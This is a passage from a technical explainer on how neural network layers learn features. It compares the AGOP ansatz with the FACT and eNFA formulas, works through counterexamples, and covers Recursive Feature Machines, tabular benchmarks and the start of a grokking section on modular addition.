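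$$\frac1n\sum_i s_ih_i^\top+\lambda W=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i s_ih_i^\top .$$

Now multiply both sides on the left by $W^\top$. By the chain rule, $W^\top s_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, written $\nabla_h\ell_i$. The result is FACT:

$$W^\top W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^\top .$$

The rest of the network can take any form, as long as $W$ acts only by multiplying the layer's input. Multiplying by $W^\top$ on the right instead gives a similar formula for $WW^\top$, which describes combinations of neurons rather than directions in the input.

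### Why no exponent needs tuning

The vector $-\nabla_h\ell_i$ points in the direction in which a small change to the layer's input would reduce the loss on example $i$ fastest, and its length measures how strongly the example still influences the layer. The vector $h_i$ is the layer's actual input. Dividing by $\lambda$ converts the remaining influence into an amount of weight, since under weak decay a small influence can sustain a large weight.

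One example is a network with one weight per layer, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, trained on a single data point, $x=1$ with label 4.1. The loss is half the squared error, and $\lambda=0.1$. Training can stop at $w_1=w_2=2$, where the output is 4 and the remaining error of 0.1 pulls each weight up as hard as decay pulls it down. The loss gradient with respect to $x$ is $-0.1\times4=-0.4$, so FACT gives $0.4/0.1=4$, which is $w_1^2$. Weaker decay would leave a smaller error, but dividing by the smaller $\lambda$ would compensate.

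The AGOP in this example is 16, so the ansatz needs a square root, and in a linear network with $L$ layers it needs the power $1/L$. FACT needs no such adjustment because the remaining error depends on depth. Suppose the slope is again 64. With two layers, each weight is 8 and the remaining error at $x=1$ is $\lambda$, so FACT gives $64=8^2$. With three layers, each weight is 4. The pull on one weight is the error times the product of the other two weights, $4\times4$, so an error of $\lambda/4$ balances the weight decay. FACT then gives $64/4=16=4^2$. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained linear networks with two to seven layers, and FACT's cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ was at least 0.999 at every depth.

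### Replacing output gradients with loss gradients

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a different change to the ansatz. They keep the outer product of a gradient with itself, but use the gradient of the loss instead of the output:

$$W^\top W\;\propto\;\frac1n\sum_i(\nabla_h\ell_i)(\nabla_h\ell_i)^\top .$$

They call this the equivariant neural feature ansatz, or eNFA. They prefer it because the original ansatz depends on an arbitrary choice of units for the outputs. Suppose a network has two outputs, and we multiply the second by 10 but have the loss function divide it by 10 again before comparing it with the label. Nothing about training changes, so $W$ is the same. But the second output's slopes now count a hundred times as much in the AGOP, so the original ansatz can't in general hold for both versions. The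 loss gradients are identical in both, so the eNFA avoids this problem, as does FACT, which also uses loss gradients. The problem matters only for networks with several outputs, because rescaling a single output multiplies the whole AGOP by a constant.

For a single output and squared loss, the three formulas are easy to compare. Writing $r_i$ for the error (label minus prediction) and $\nabla f_i$ for the output's gradient at $h_i$, they are

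$$\text{AGOP}=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top,\qquad \text{eNFA}=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top,\qquad \text{FACT}=\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_i r_i\,\nabla f_i\,h_i^\top .$$

The eNFA is an AGOP that gives more weight to examples with larger errors. FACT uses the error without squaring it and replaces one of the gradients with the input. The factor $h_i$, which the AGOP contains only indirectly, accounts for the extra weight that bright pixels gain. In particular, if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, its column of $W$ must be zero once training has converged.

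### Tests on digits and photographs

In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier, where FACT generally matched $W^\top W$ better than the AGOP did, the hidden layers were 1,024 and 3,072 neurons wide. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained these networks with squared loss until the loss on a batch of training examples fell to 0.001. In the 2026 version of the paper, Adserà and colleagues give exact Pearson correlations for the first layer:

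| Training data | Weight decay | FACT | FACT, symmetrised | Square root of AGOP | Square root of eNFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.001 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.793 | 0.797 |
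| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 0.722 | 0.714 |

$W^\top W$ is always symmetric, but FACT's right-hand side need not be until training has fully converged. The symmetrised version corrects for this by taking the square root of the product of FACT and its transpose, which also equals $W^\top W$ at convergence.

Since FACT is a theorem, a score below 1 means only that training stopped before the gradient reached zero, and high scores are weak evidence for any theory of features. The AGOP's scores are more informative. On the full MNIST set, FACT's score of 0.999 indicates that the first layer had almost converged, yet the AGOP's square root scored only 0.909, so incomplete training doesn't explain the mismatch. The researchers found that the plain AGOP and eNFA matched less well than their square roots, but they don't report other powers, one of which might have matched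 better.

### Where a square root can come from

FACT also suggests why the square root of the AGOP often fits reasonably well. For a single output and squared loss, multiplying FACT by its transpose gives

$$(W^\top W)^2=\frac{1}{(n\lambda)^2}\sum_{i,j}r_ir_j\,(h_i\cdot h_j)\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_j^\top .$$

If different inputs are nearly perpendicular, only the terms with $i=j$ matter. If the inputs also have equal lengths, the sum is proportional to the eNFA, so $W^\top W$ is proportional to the eNFA's square root. If the errors also have roughly equal sizes, the eNFA is proportional to the AGOP, which gives the ansatz with $\alpha=1/2$.

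These conditions only roughly describe real data. Photographs, for instance, are far from perpendicular to one another because pixel values are never negative. When the conditions fail, the ansatz can still hold for other reasons, as it does in balanced linear networks, but FACT no longer provides a reason to expect it. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also compare the two in kernel machines, where FACT can replace the AGOP with little effect on accuracy.

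### Six relations from noise and weight decay

The Canonical Representation Hypothesis of Ziyin and colleagues concerns three matrices on each side of a layer. On the input side, these are the average outer product of the activations, the average outer product of the loss gradients, and $W^\top W$. The output side has the corresponding three, with $WW^\top$ in place of $W^\top W$. The hypothesis is that after training, the three matrices on each side are proportional to one another. This gives six pairwise relations, one of which is the eNFA.

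The argument relies on the noise in SGD. Each step uses only a few examples, so the weights keep jittering even when the average step is zero. The jitter tends to enlarge the layer's weighted sums $z$, while weight decay shrinks them. Let $g$ be the negative loss gradient with respect to $z$, let $H$ and $G$ be the average outer products of $z$ and $g$ with themselves, let $\eta$ be the step size, and let $c$ be the mean squared length of the layer's input. If these lengths hardly vary between examples, then in a steady state

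$$c\,\big(\mathbb E[gz^\top]+\mathbb E[zg^\top]\big)-2\lambda H+\eta c^2G=0 .$$

The first term comes from learning, the second from weight decay and the third from noise. At a point where the average weight update is zero, the calculation behind FACT gives $\mathbb E[gz^\top]=\lambda WW^\top$. Substituting this gives

$$H=c\,WW^\top+\frac{\eta c^2}{2\lambda}\,G .$$

This equation links the three output-side matrices but doesn't make them proportional. To obtain all six relations, Ziyin and colleagues also require $W^\top W$ and $WW^\top$ to stop changing on average. They acknowledge that this requirement conflicts with the noise, because a zero average update and a steady $WW^\top$ together imply that individual updates have no variance. Small-batch SGD will rarely have zero variance in every direction, and they consider this a main reason the relations break.

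If all six relations held exactly, each matrix would have only two eigenvalues, zero and one positive value. The layer would pass on some directions with equal strength and discard the rest. Every power of such a matrix is proportional to the matrix, so the exponent in the ansatz would no longer matter. Ziyin and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the hypothesis is equivalent to *neural collapse* in classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. In neural collapse, all images of a class produce the same activations just before the last layer.

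Their experiments support the hypothesis under some conditions. In a fully connected network with six layers, all six relations held closely when weight decay was strong. When it was weak, one relation on each side still held well, and on the input side this was the eNFA, as their theory predicts. In a transformer with about 100 million parameters, trained on web text, they compared the eigenvalues of the activation and gradient matrices for each attention head's output. The activation eigenvalues grew roughly as the cube of the gradient eigenvalues in the first layer, as the square in the second, and in proportion in later layers. Their theory allows positive exponents between $1/3$ and 3 but doesn't predict which layer will have which. They normalised the vectors and subtracted the means before comparing them, so their correlations aren't directly comparable with those for FACT.

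### A counterexample with two neurons

The MNIST scores show that the ansatz is inexact in practice. Tansley and colleagues give an example in which it fails for every power, even though the network computes the target perfectly. The target is

$$f(x)=\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0),$$

and the inputs fall in each of the four quadrants with equal probability. A network with two ReLU neurons and no biases can compute this by giving the first neuron the weights $(1,0)$, the second $(0,1)$, and both an output weight of 1. $W^\top W$ is then the identity matrix.

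The gradient of $f$ is $(1,1)$ if both inputs are positive, $(1,0)$ if only the first is, $(0,1)$ if only the second is, and $(0,0)$ if neither is. (The paper prints these conditions as "greater than 1", but its result is the one for zero.) Averaging the four outer products gives the EGOP:

$$\frac14\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

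The EGOP has eigenvalues $3/4$ along $(1,1)$ and $1/4$ along $(1,-1)$. Raising it to the power $\alpha$ makes their ratio $3^\alpha$, which is greater than 1 for every positive $\alpha$, so the result can't be proportional to the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are equal. With a large sample, the AGOP is close to the EGOP and fails in the same way.

No other weights that compute the same function satisfy the ansatz. The function has kinks along the lines $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$, and each neuron can produce a kink only along the line perpendicular to its weights. With two neurons, we can therefore only scale up a neuron's incoming weights and scale down its output weight to match. This changes the diagonal of $W^\top W$ but leaves the off-diagonal entries at zero, while every positive power of the EGOP has positive off-diagonal entries.

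The example disproves exact proportionality, but the usual correlation tests wouldn't detect the failure. The identity has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the EGOP and 0.97 with the EGOP's square root. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1, as it was for the hand-built network.

Extra width makes the ansatz possible again. Tansley and colleagues add a third neuron with incoming weights $(1,1)$ and an output weight of zero. The function is unchanged, but

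$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which is exactly four times the EGOP, so the ansatz holds with $\alpha=1$. But the neuron that rescues the ansatz contributes nothing to the output. Weight decay would shrink its incoming weights, since they add to the penalty without reducing the loss. Some of the extra solutions that width allows satisfy the ansatz, but training still has to choose one of those.

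### A data set that separates the two formulas

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a data set on which training itself leads to weights that disagree with the AGOP. Each data point has four inputs, and the target is

$$y=\tau x_1x_2+x_3x_4,$$

with $\tau=0.02$ in their experiment. All but one in 100,000 data points are identical, with $x=(1,1,0,0)$. In the rare remainder, each input is 0, 1 or 2 at random. The network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their weighted sums.

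The common point dominates the AGOP. The target's gradient is $(\tau x_2,\tau x_1,x_4,x_3)$, which equals $(0.02,\,0.02,\,0,\,0)$ at the common point, so the first two diagonal entries of the AGOP are about $0.02^2=0.0004$. Only the rare points contribute to the last two. These points occur with probability 0.00001 and have a mean squared slope of $5/3$, so the last two entries are about 0.000017. By this measure, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 24 times as important as $x_3$ and $x_4$.

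Weight decay has the opposite effect. Among networks that compute the same function, it favours the one with the smallest total squared weight, which doesn't depend on how often each kind of data point occurs. For squaring neurons, representing a product with coefficient $q$ using the least total squared weight takes squared first-layer weight proportional to $q^{2/3}$. The coefficient of $x_3x_4$ is 50 times that of $x_1x_2$, so the favoured network puts about $50^{2/3}\approx14$ times as much squared first-layer weight on $x_3$ and $x_4$ as on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

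If the network fitted the target exactly in this way, the AGOP and $W^\top W$ would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. In a trained network with ten neurons, the researchers measured less than 0.068, whereas FACT's similarity to $W^\top W$ was 0.994. FACT handles the rare points correctly because it weights each point by its error. A neuron that responds only to $x_3$ and $x_4$ is inactive at the common point, so only the rare points can counteract the decay of its weights. Because these points seldom occur, their remaining errors must be much larger than the error at the common point.

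Taking the AGOP's square root reduces the imbalance, and the cosine similarity for the exact fit at these settings would be about 0.24. But Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that, for any positive power of the AGOP, the similarity can be made as close to zero as desired by choosing the rarity of the varied points, the coefficient $\tau$ and the weight decay. The theorem applies to every set of weights that minimises the training objective, in any network with at least seven hidden neurons, so widening the network doesn't make the ansatz hold in this example.

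Few real data sets consist almost entirely of copies of one example, so the result doesn't suggest the AGOP is usually this misleading. But the same cause could have milder effects on other data. The AGOP counts every example equally, including the many easy ones that no longer influence the weights, and a pattern that matters only in rare examples can need large weights but have little effect on the average.

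### Shared directions without matching sizes

Both counterexamples mainly concern eigenvalues. In the two-neuron example, the identity matrix shares the EGOP's eigenvectors because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity. In the adversarial data set, the least-weight network has nearly the same eigenvectors as the AGOP, but their order by eigenvalue is different. So neither example contradicts the weaker condition that Nyström studies, which requires only that the eigenvectors agree.

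Even this condition can fail. The rescaling described earlier turns the two-neuron network's $W^\top W$ into $\mathrm{diag}(9,1)$. The eigenvectors of this matrix lie along the input axes, but those of the EGOP lie along the diagonals.

Unlike FACT, Nyström's equations hold at every moment of training. They split the mismatch between $K$ and $WW^\top$ into four sources: mismatch passed back from later layers, imbalance between neighbouring layers, variation in the gradients between data points, and the way ReLU switches neurons on and off. In the inner layers of deeper networks, the first two largely cancelled, leaving a total much smaller than the individual contributions. The mismatch caused by ReLU's switching didn't shrink as the networks learned. $K$ and $WW^\top$ can therefore agree closely while individual sources of mismatch remain, and Nyström concludes that alignment isn't a universal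 consequence of training.

Direct measurements also show good agreement on directions and poor agreement on sizes. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) examined ReLU networks learning targets with 6 to 12 relevant directions. The AGOP's top eigenvectors lay close to the relevant subspace, with an average squared cosine between 0.85 and 0.96. That subspace contained 83% to 90% of the AGOP's total eigenvalue but only 29% to 50% of the squared weight. If $W^\top W$ were proportional to the AGOP, these two shares would be equal. Raising the AGOP to a power below 1 might close part of the gap, because it increases small eigenvalues relative to large ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

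Tansley and colleagues found a closer match in ReLU networks with two to five layers, trained with weight decay on a target with 5 relevant directions among 20 inputs. The singular values of the first layer's weights showed the target's low-dimensional structure at every depth, and more clearly with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. This is consistent with FACT, since weight decay removes weight that does not help reduce the loss, including any left over from random initialization.

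### Mechanism or consistency check

FACT is exact only if the network is trained with weight decay and training has converged. Without weight decay ($\lambda=0$), a perfect fit makes its right-hand side zero divided by zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that FACT's correlation with $W^\top W$ was poor for most of training, then rose sharply to near-perfect at the end. The symmetrised version did somewhat better before then. FACT therefore describes the features a network ends up with but explains little about how they develop, and it need not hold for a model whose training stops while the loss is still falling.

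A deeper objection is that FACT only restates the condition that the gradient is zero. The weights appear on both sides of the equation because they determine the activations $h_i$ and the errors, and the loss gradient $\nabla_h\ell_i$ contains $W^\top$ as a factor. Setting $W=0$ makes both sides zero whatever the data, so even a layer that has learned nothing satisfies FACT. If training could stop at several points, good or bad, FACT holds at all of them, so it can't explain why gradient descent reaches a particular one.

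A similar objection applies to the original ansatz. *A thread into which I’ll occasionally post notes on some ML(?) papers*, a set of forum notes on the 2022 preprint, points out that if $\alpha=1$ and $W$ is invertible, we can cancel $W$ from both sides. That leaves only the claim that $K$ is proportional to the identity, which constrains $W$ very little. According to the notes, though, this claim might be true only for particular weights, in which case the ansatz would constrain $W$. The cancellation also doesn't work for $\alpha=1/2$, and the $K$ that Beaglehole and colleagues measured was far from the identity.

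The objection to calling either formula a "mechanism" is right, in that neither describes the steps by which gradient descent finds features. But a consistency condition can still be informative. FACT rules out weights that no remaining error sustains, and it explains how a rare example can shape a layer more than a common one. The ansatz is a riskier claim because it doesn't follow from the definition of convergence. Where it holds, one can predict a layer's weights, up to scale, from the function the network computes from that layer onwards, without knowing the labels, errors or weight decay, all of which FACT needs.

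## Finding features without a neural network

If the AGOP shows which directions matter, a model could use it to learn features without layers or gradient descent. Kernel machines are an obvious candidate because their fixed similarity measure gives irrelevant input features as much weight as relevant ones. In the 2022 preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which repeatedly fits a kernel machine, computes its AGOP and uses that AGOP to update the similarity measure.

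### The algorithm

The kernel contains a $d\times d$ matrix $M$ that sets how much a difference in each direction counts. For the Laplace kernel,

$$K_M(x,z)=\exp\big(-\gamma\|x-z\|_M\big),\qquad \|x-z\|_M^2=(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z).$$

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit the kernel machine $f(x)=\sum_i c_iK_M(x,x_i)$ by solving $(K+n\lambda I)\,c=y$. Here $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of training points, and $\lambda\ge0$ is a penalty that keeps the fit smooth.
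3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function, $A$.
4. Replace $M$ with $A^s$ for some power $s>0$, and return to step 2.

With $s=1$, the new squared distance between $x$ and $z$ is $(x-z)^\top A\,(x-z)$. This is the mean squared change in the output, to first order, when every data point moves by $x-z$. Two points are therefore close if they differ only in ways that hardly affect the current predictions. The 2022 preprint used $s=1$, but *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives $1/2$ as the common choice. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives ten rounds as the usual maximum and keeps the round that predicts held-out examples best.

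The gradients have a simple formula. For the Laplace kernel,

$$\nabla f(x)=-\gamma\sum_i c_i\,K_M(x,x_i)\,\frac{M(x-x_i)}{\|x-x_i\|_M},$$

leaving out any term with $x=x_i$, where the kernel has a kink. Every term contains $M$, so if one round gives a direction a weight of exactly zero, no later round can restore it. This makes the first fit important. It captures mainly the simplest part of the target, but that is enough for the result of Zhu and colleagues on recovering the central subspace. In their version of the update, the relevant directions gain weight while the others stay almost unchanged.

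Steps 3 and 4 could use any predictor with gradients, not just a kernel machine. According to *K-Inverse-RFM*, researchers have also used RFMs for modular arithmetic and for steering language models.

### One round by hand

Suppose there are four training points, $(1,2)$, $(1,-2)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, and the label equals the first input. The second input is irrelevant, but it varies twice as much as the first. We use a Gaussian kernel, $K_M(x,z)=\exp(-\|x-z\|_M^2/4)$, to keep the arithmetic short.

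At the start, the nearest neighbour of $(1,2)$ is $(-1,2)$, which has the opposite label. With $\lambda=0$, the kernel machine still fits all four labels exactly, using coefficients of $1.55$ for the positive points and $-1.55$ for the negative ones. At every training point, the fitted function has a slope of $0.582$ in the first input and either $0.036$ or $-0.036$ in the second. The products of the two slopes cancel when averaged, so

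$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.339&0\\0&0.0013\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.582&0\\0&0.036\end{pmatrix}.$$

Using $A^{1/2}$ as the new $M$ changes the distances from $(1,2)$ to its two nearest neighbours:

| Neighbour of $(1,2)$ | Label | Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,2)$ | opposite | 4 | 2.33 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
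| $(1,-2)$ | same | 16 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The nearest neighbour is now the point with the same label. The prediction at the new point $(1,4)$, where the correct answer is 1, also improves, from 0.36 with the first fit to 0.90 after refitting with the new distances. A second update changes the weights only slightly, to 0.74 and 0.033, so most of the change in this example comes from the first update.

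For this to work, the first fit only needed a steeper slope in the relevant input than in the irrelevant one, even if it was inaccurate in places. If the slope had been steeper in the irrelevant input, the update would have made the distances worse, and a smaller power $s$ would have reduced this effect.

### The 121 tables

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested RFMs on the 121 tabular classification tasks described earlier. They tuned the number of rounds, up to five, along with other settings. On small tables they also tuned whether to use all of $M$ or only its diagonal. The random forest in the comparison, which averages many decision trees, had been the best of 179 methods in an earlier study of the same tables.

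| Method | Average accuracy | Tables where accuracy is at least 95% of the best method's | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% | 85.96% | 17.8 |
| Laplace kernel | 83.76% | 74.38% | 28.5 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% | 68.60% | 33.6 |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 68.60% | 33.5 |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 53.72% | 44.1 |

The comparison with the Laplace kernel is the most informative, because an RFM that never updates $M$ is a Laplace kernel machine. Feature learning added 1.6 percentage points, mainly on the larger tables. The plain Laplace kernel beat the random forest by 1.8 points, so about half of the RFM's lead over older methods does not come from the AGOP. RFMs took 40 minutes for all the tables, compared with 5 hours for the neural networks.

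A second benchmark included stronger competition from gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The results were mixed, although Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that RFMs generally outperform tree-based models. On classification, RFMs averaged 83.84% accuracy and XGBoost, a popular boosting program, averaged 83.63%. On regression, where the target is a number, XGBoost had the higher average $R^2$ (the share of the target's variation that the predictions explain), 0.780 against 0.776, and the better average rank, 2.13 against 3.00. RFMs took 3,600 hours of computing, compared with 20,000 for each of the other methods.

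In 2025, Boix-Adsera and colleagues repeated the first benchmark on 120 of the tables and also tried an RFM that uses FACT in place of the AGOP:

| Update | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FACT | 85.22% |
| AGOP | 85.10% |
| FACT, averaged with the previous $M$ | 84.99% |
| None (Laplace kernel) | 83.71% |

Feature learning still gave a gain of about 1.4 points. FACT and the AGOP differ by only 0.12 points, which is too little to show that either is better, since the AGOP version's average differs by 0.27 points between the two studies.

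### Trees of kernel machines

A plain RFM learns one matrix, averaged over the whole data set, so it can't show that different inputs matter in different regions. Beaglehole and colleagues give the example of a target that depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive, and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. A plain RFM marks all seven inputs as relevant everywhere.

Their method, xRFM, first divides the data. It fits an RFM to a random subsample for one round, takes the top eigenvector $v$ of the AGOP, and splits the full data set at the median of $v\cdot x$. It repeats this on each half until no group has more than a set number of examples, typically 60,000, and then trains a separate RFM on each group. In the example, the first split falls on $x_0$, and each group's RFM then finds the three inputs that matter there. Splitting along the AGOP's top eigenvector also worked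 better than splitting along random directions or the directions in which the inputs vary most. Dividing the data keeps training time manageable, because the time needed to solve the equations for a single kernel machine grows faster than the square of the number of examples.

xRFM also adapts the kernel to tables. Rotating the data doesn't change the result of the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, but a table's columns usually have individual meanings, such as age or price. xRFM can therefore use a wider family of kernels, some of which treat the column directions as special, and can keep only the diagonal of the AGOP. Decision trees are similarly biased toward single columns, which may explain part of their success on tables. On the regression tasks of the TALENT benchmark, xRFM was significantly more accurate than the original RFM, but this doesn't show how much each change contributed.

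The AGOPs also show roughly which features the model uses. For house prices in California, the largest diagonal entry was for longitude, which is plausible because the coast and many of the state's large cities are in the west. For taxi tips in New York, the pickup location mattered much more for one group of journeys than for another.

### How the method compares now

When xRFM appeared in August 2025, Beaglehole and colleagues reported that it had the best results among 32 methods on TALENT's 100 regression tasks. It ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. On a reduced version of TabArena, a public leaderboard with 51 data sets, tuned xRFM was among the top three for regression.

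xRFM has since fallen well behind the leaders. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the full TabArena standings from October 2026, in which xRFM's best version ranks 41st of 99 entries overall and 32nd on regression. Several entries may be versions of the same model. TabArena uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated method does better on a given data set. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. The table gives each method's best version, which combines several tuned models for every method except Kumo-Tabular.

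| Method | Type | Overall | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 1,670 | 1,464 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,422 | 1,476 | 1,441 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,521 | 1,400 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,444 | 1,365 |
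| xRFM | RFMs in a tree | 1,336 | 1,495 | 1,322 |

On regression, xRFM is level with the boosted trees, given error margins of about 90 points, but it is weaker on classification. It also depends heavily on tuning. With default settings, its overall rating drops by about 300 points, to just above that of the default random forest.

The largest gap is between RFMs and the tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model once, usually on synthetic tables, and it then uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the remaining labels without further training (*Seldon TFM family*, 2026). These models have also ended the speed advantage that RFMs had over neural networks in 2022. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that on TabArena's classification tasks, the foundation model of that name needs about 2 seconds of fitting per 1,000 rows, compared with 382 seconds for tuned LightGBM and 2,879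 for tuned RealMLP.

The leaderboard is weak evidence of whether the AGOP finds good features, because the methods differ in many other ways. A foundation model, for instance, has already been trained on many other tables. The comparison between kernel machines with and without the AGOP update is still better evidence.

### Why the AGOP and FACT updates behave alike

FACT and the AGOP work equally well in an RFM, which is surprising because FACT comes from a stationarity condition and the AGOP from a measure of sensitivity. Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain this by writing both in terms of the kernel machine's coefficients.

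For a single output and squared loss, FACT weights each example by $r_i/(n\lambda)$, where $r_i$ is the remaining error. In a kernel machine, the equation $(K+n\lambda I)\,c=y$ rearranges to $n\lambda c=y-Kc$. The right-hand side is the vector of remaining errors, so $c_i=r_i/(n\lambda)$ and

$$\text{FACT}=\sum_i c_i\,\nabla f(x_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

The division by $\lambda$ has disappeared, so this form can still make sense when $\lambda$ is zero, unlike the formula for networks.

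Now suppose the kernel depends only on the inner product of the reweighted inputs, $K_M(x,z)=k(x^\top Mz)$. The quadratic kernel $(x^\top Mz)^2$ is one example. The gradient at training point $x_l$ is then $\sum_i c_i\,k'(x_l^\top Mx_i)\,Mx_i$. Substituting this into both formulas, and multiplying FACT by $M$ on the right, gives

$$\text{AGOP}=\sum_{i,j}\tau_{ij}\;c_ic_j\,(Mx_i)(Mx_j)^\top,\qquad \text{FACT}\cdot M=\sum_{i,j}\kappa_{ij}\;c_ic_j\,(Mx_i)(Mx_j)^\top,$$

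with the weights

$$\kappa_{ij}=k'(x_i^\top Mx_j),\qquad \tau_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_l\kappa_{li}\,\kappa_{lj}.$$

The two sums contain the same terms with different weights. For common kernels, $\kappa_{ij}$ measures how similar two data points are, while $\tau_{ij}$ measures how alike their similarities to the whole data set are. The AGOP update is $M\leftarrow\text{AGOP}^{1/2}$, and the update for the version of FACT that averages with the previous matrix is $M\leftarrow(\text{FACT}\cdot M)^{1/2}$. If $\tau_{ij}$ were exactly proportional to $\kappa_{ij}$, the two updates would give the same matrix up to scale.

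In matrix form, $\tau=\kappa^2/n$, so $\tau$ and $\kappa$ are nearly proportional if one eigenvalue of $\kappa$ dominates, as $G$ and $G^2$ are early in network training. With a linear kernel, $k(t)=t$, every $\kappa_{ij}$ and $\tau_{ij}$ equals 1, so $\tau$ and $\kappa$ agree exactly.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the proportionality on addition modulo 61, after the last round of an RFM with FACT updates. A straight line through zero related the two sets of weights with an $R^2$ of 0.987, a close fit, but for only one task at one point in training. In their tests on this task, the two versions both reached 100% test accuracy but ended up with different matrices, so small differences between the updates can add up over many rounds. The derivation also does not cover the results on tables, where the researchers used the Laplace kernel, which depends on distances, not inner products.

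### What RFMs imply about networks

RFMs show that the AGOP is enough to give a kernel machine useful features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also describe RFMs as using the same feature learning mechanism as neural networks. Their main evidence is that the two learn similar features. For 12 CelebA tasks, they compared the top eigenvector of a network's first-layer $W^\top W$ with that of an RFM's $M$ after one round. The correlation was at least 0.995 in every task, even though the RFM had no access to the network.

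However, two methods can find the same features in different ways. If the labels depend mainly on one direction, any method that learns the task well has to find that direction. For example, in the results with FACT, replacing the AGOP with another matrix left the accuracy on tabular data almost unchanged. So even if an update rule works well in a kernel machine, that doesn't show which rule networks follow, if they follow one at all.

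RFMs and networks also succeed on different problems. In one of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests, the target was a fourth-degree polynomial of a single direction among ten inputs. The RFM recovered the direction accurately and predicted far better than a network with one hidden layer, which would have needed changes to its training to find the direction. On mathematical tasks with corrupted data, networks do better, and *K-Inverse-RFM* modifies the algorithm to match them. The two methods could still share a principle, since their results may differ because an RFM completes a fit before each update, while a network changes its features and predictions together. But the different results make it harder to treat the RFM as a faithful model of network training.

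Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest a different connection between RFMs and neural networks. Since the AGOP update approximates the FACT update, an RFM may be roughly minimising the kernel machine's loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights $W$ that reweight its inputs, where $M=W^\top W$. A network trained with weight decay minimises an objective of the same form, so the two could learn similar features without the network computing an AGOP.

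Only data on which the AGOP and FACT disagree can separate the explanations, such as the data set with one very common example. The trained network's weights did not follow the AGOP on that data set, which is evidence against the AGOP as a universal mechanism.

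## Why relevant features can appear suddenly

In the star experiment, the network fitted its training images before its first layer had learned the useful feature. On some tasks the delay is much longer. A model fits all its training data but stays at chance accuracy on new examples for a long time, then quickly rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this *grokking* and often study it with modular addition, because they can write down what a network trained on that task computes.

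### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. For example, $3+4=7$, which is 2 modulo 5. The model receives two numbers $a$ and $b$, each as a list of $p$ digits that are all 0 except for a 1 marking the number. With $p=5$, the number 3 is $(0,0,0,1,0)$. This encoding carries no information about arithmetic, since 3 is as far from 4 as it is from 0. The model trains on a random part of the $p^2$ possible pairs and must predict the answers for the rest. Mallinar and colleagues point out in *Emergence in non-neural models* that most learning tasks have smooth targets, so a model can rely on similar inputs having similar answers, but that doesn't help here.

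Small networks find a solution based on waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, credit its discovery to several groups, including Nanda and co-authors and Gromov, both in 2023. The network places each number on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where the frequency $k$ is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. To score a candidate answer $c$, the network in effect computes

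$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

which is 1 if $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. With $p=5$ there are two distinct frequencies. For $3+4$ they give these scores:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
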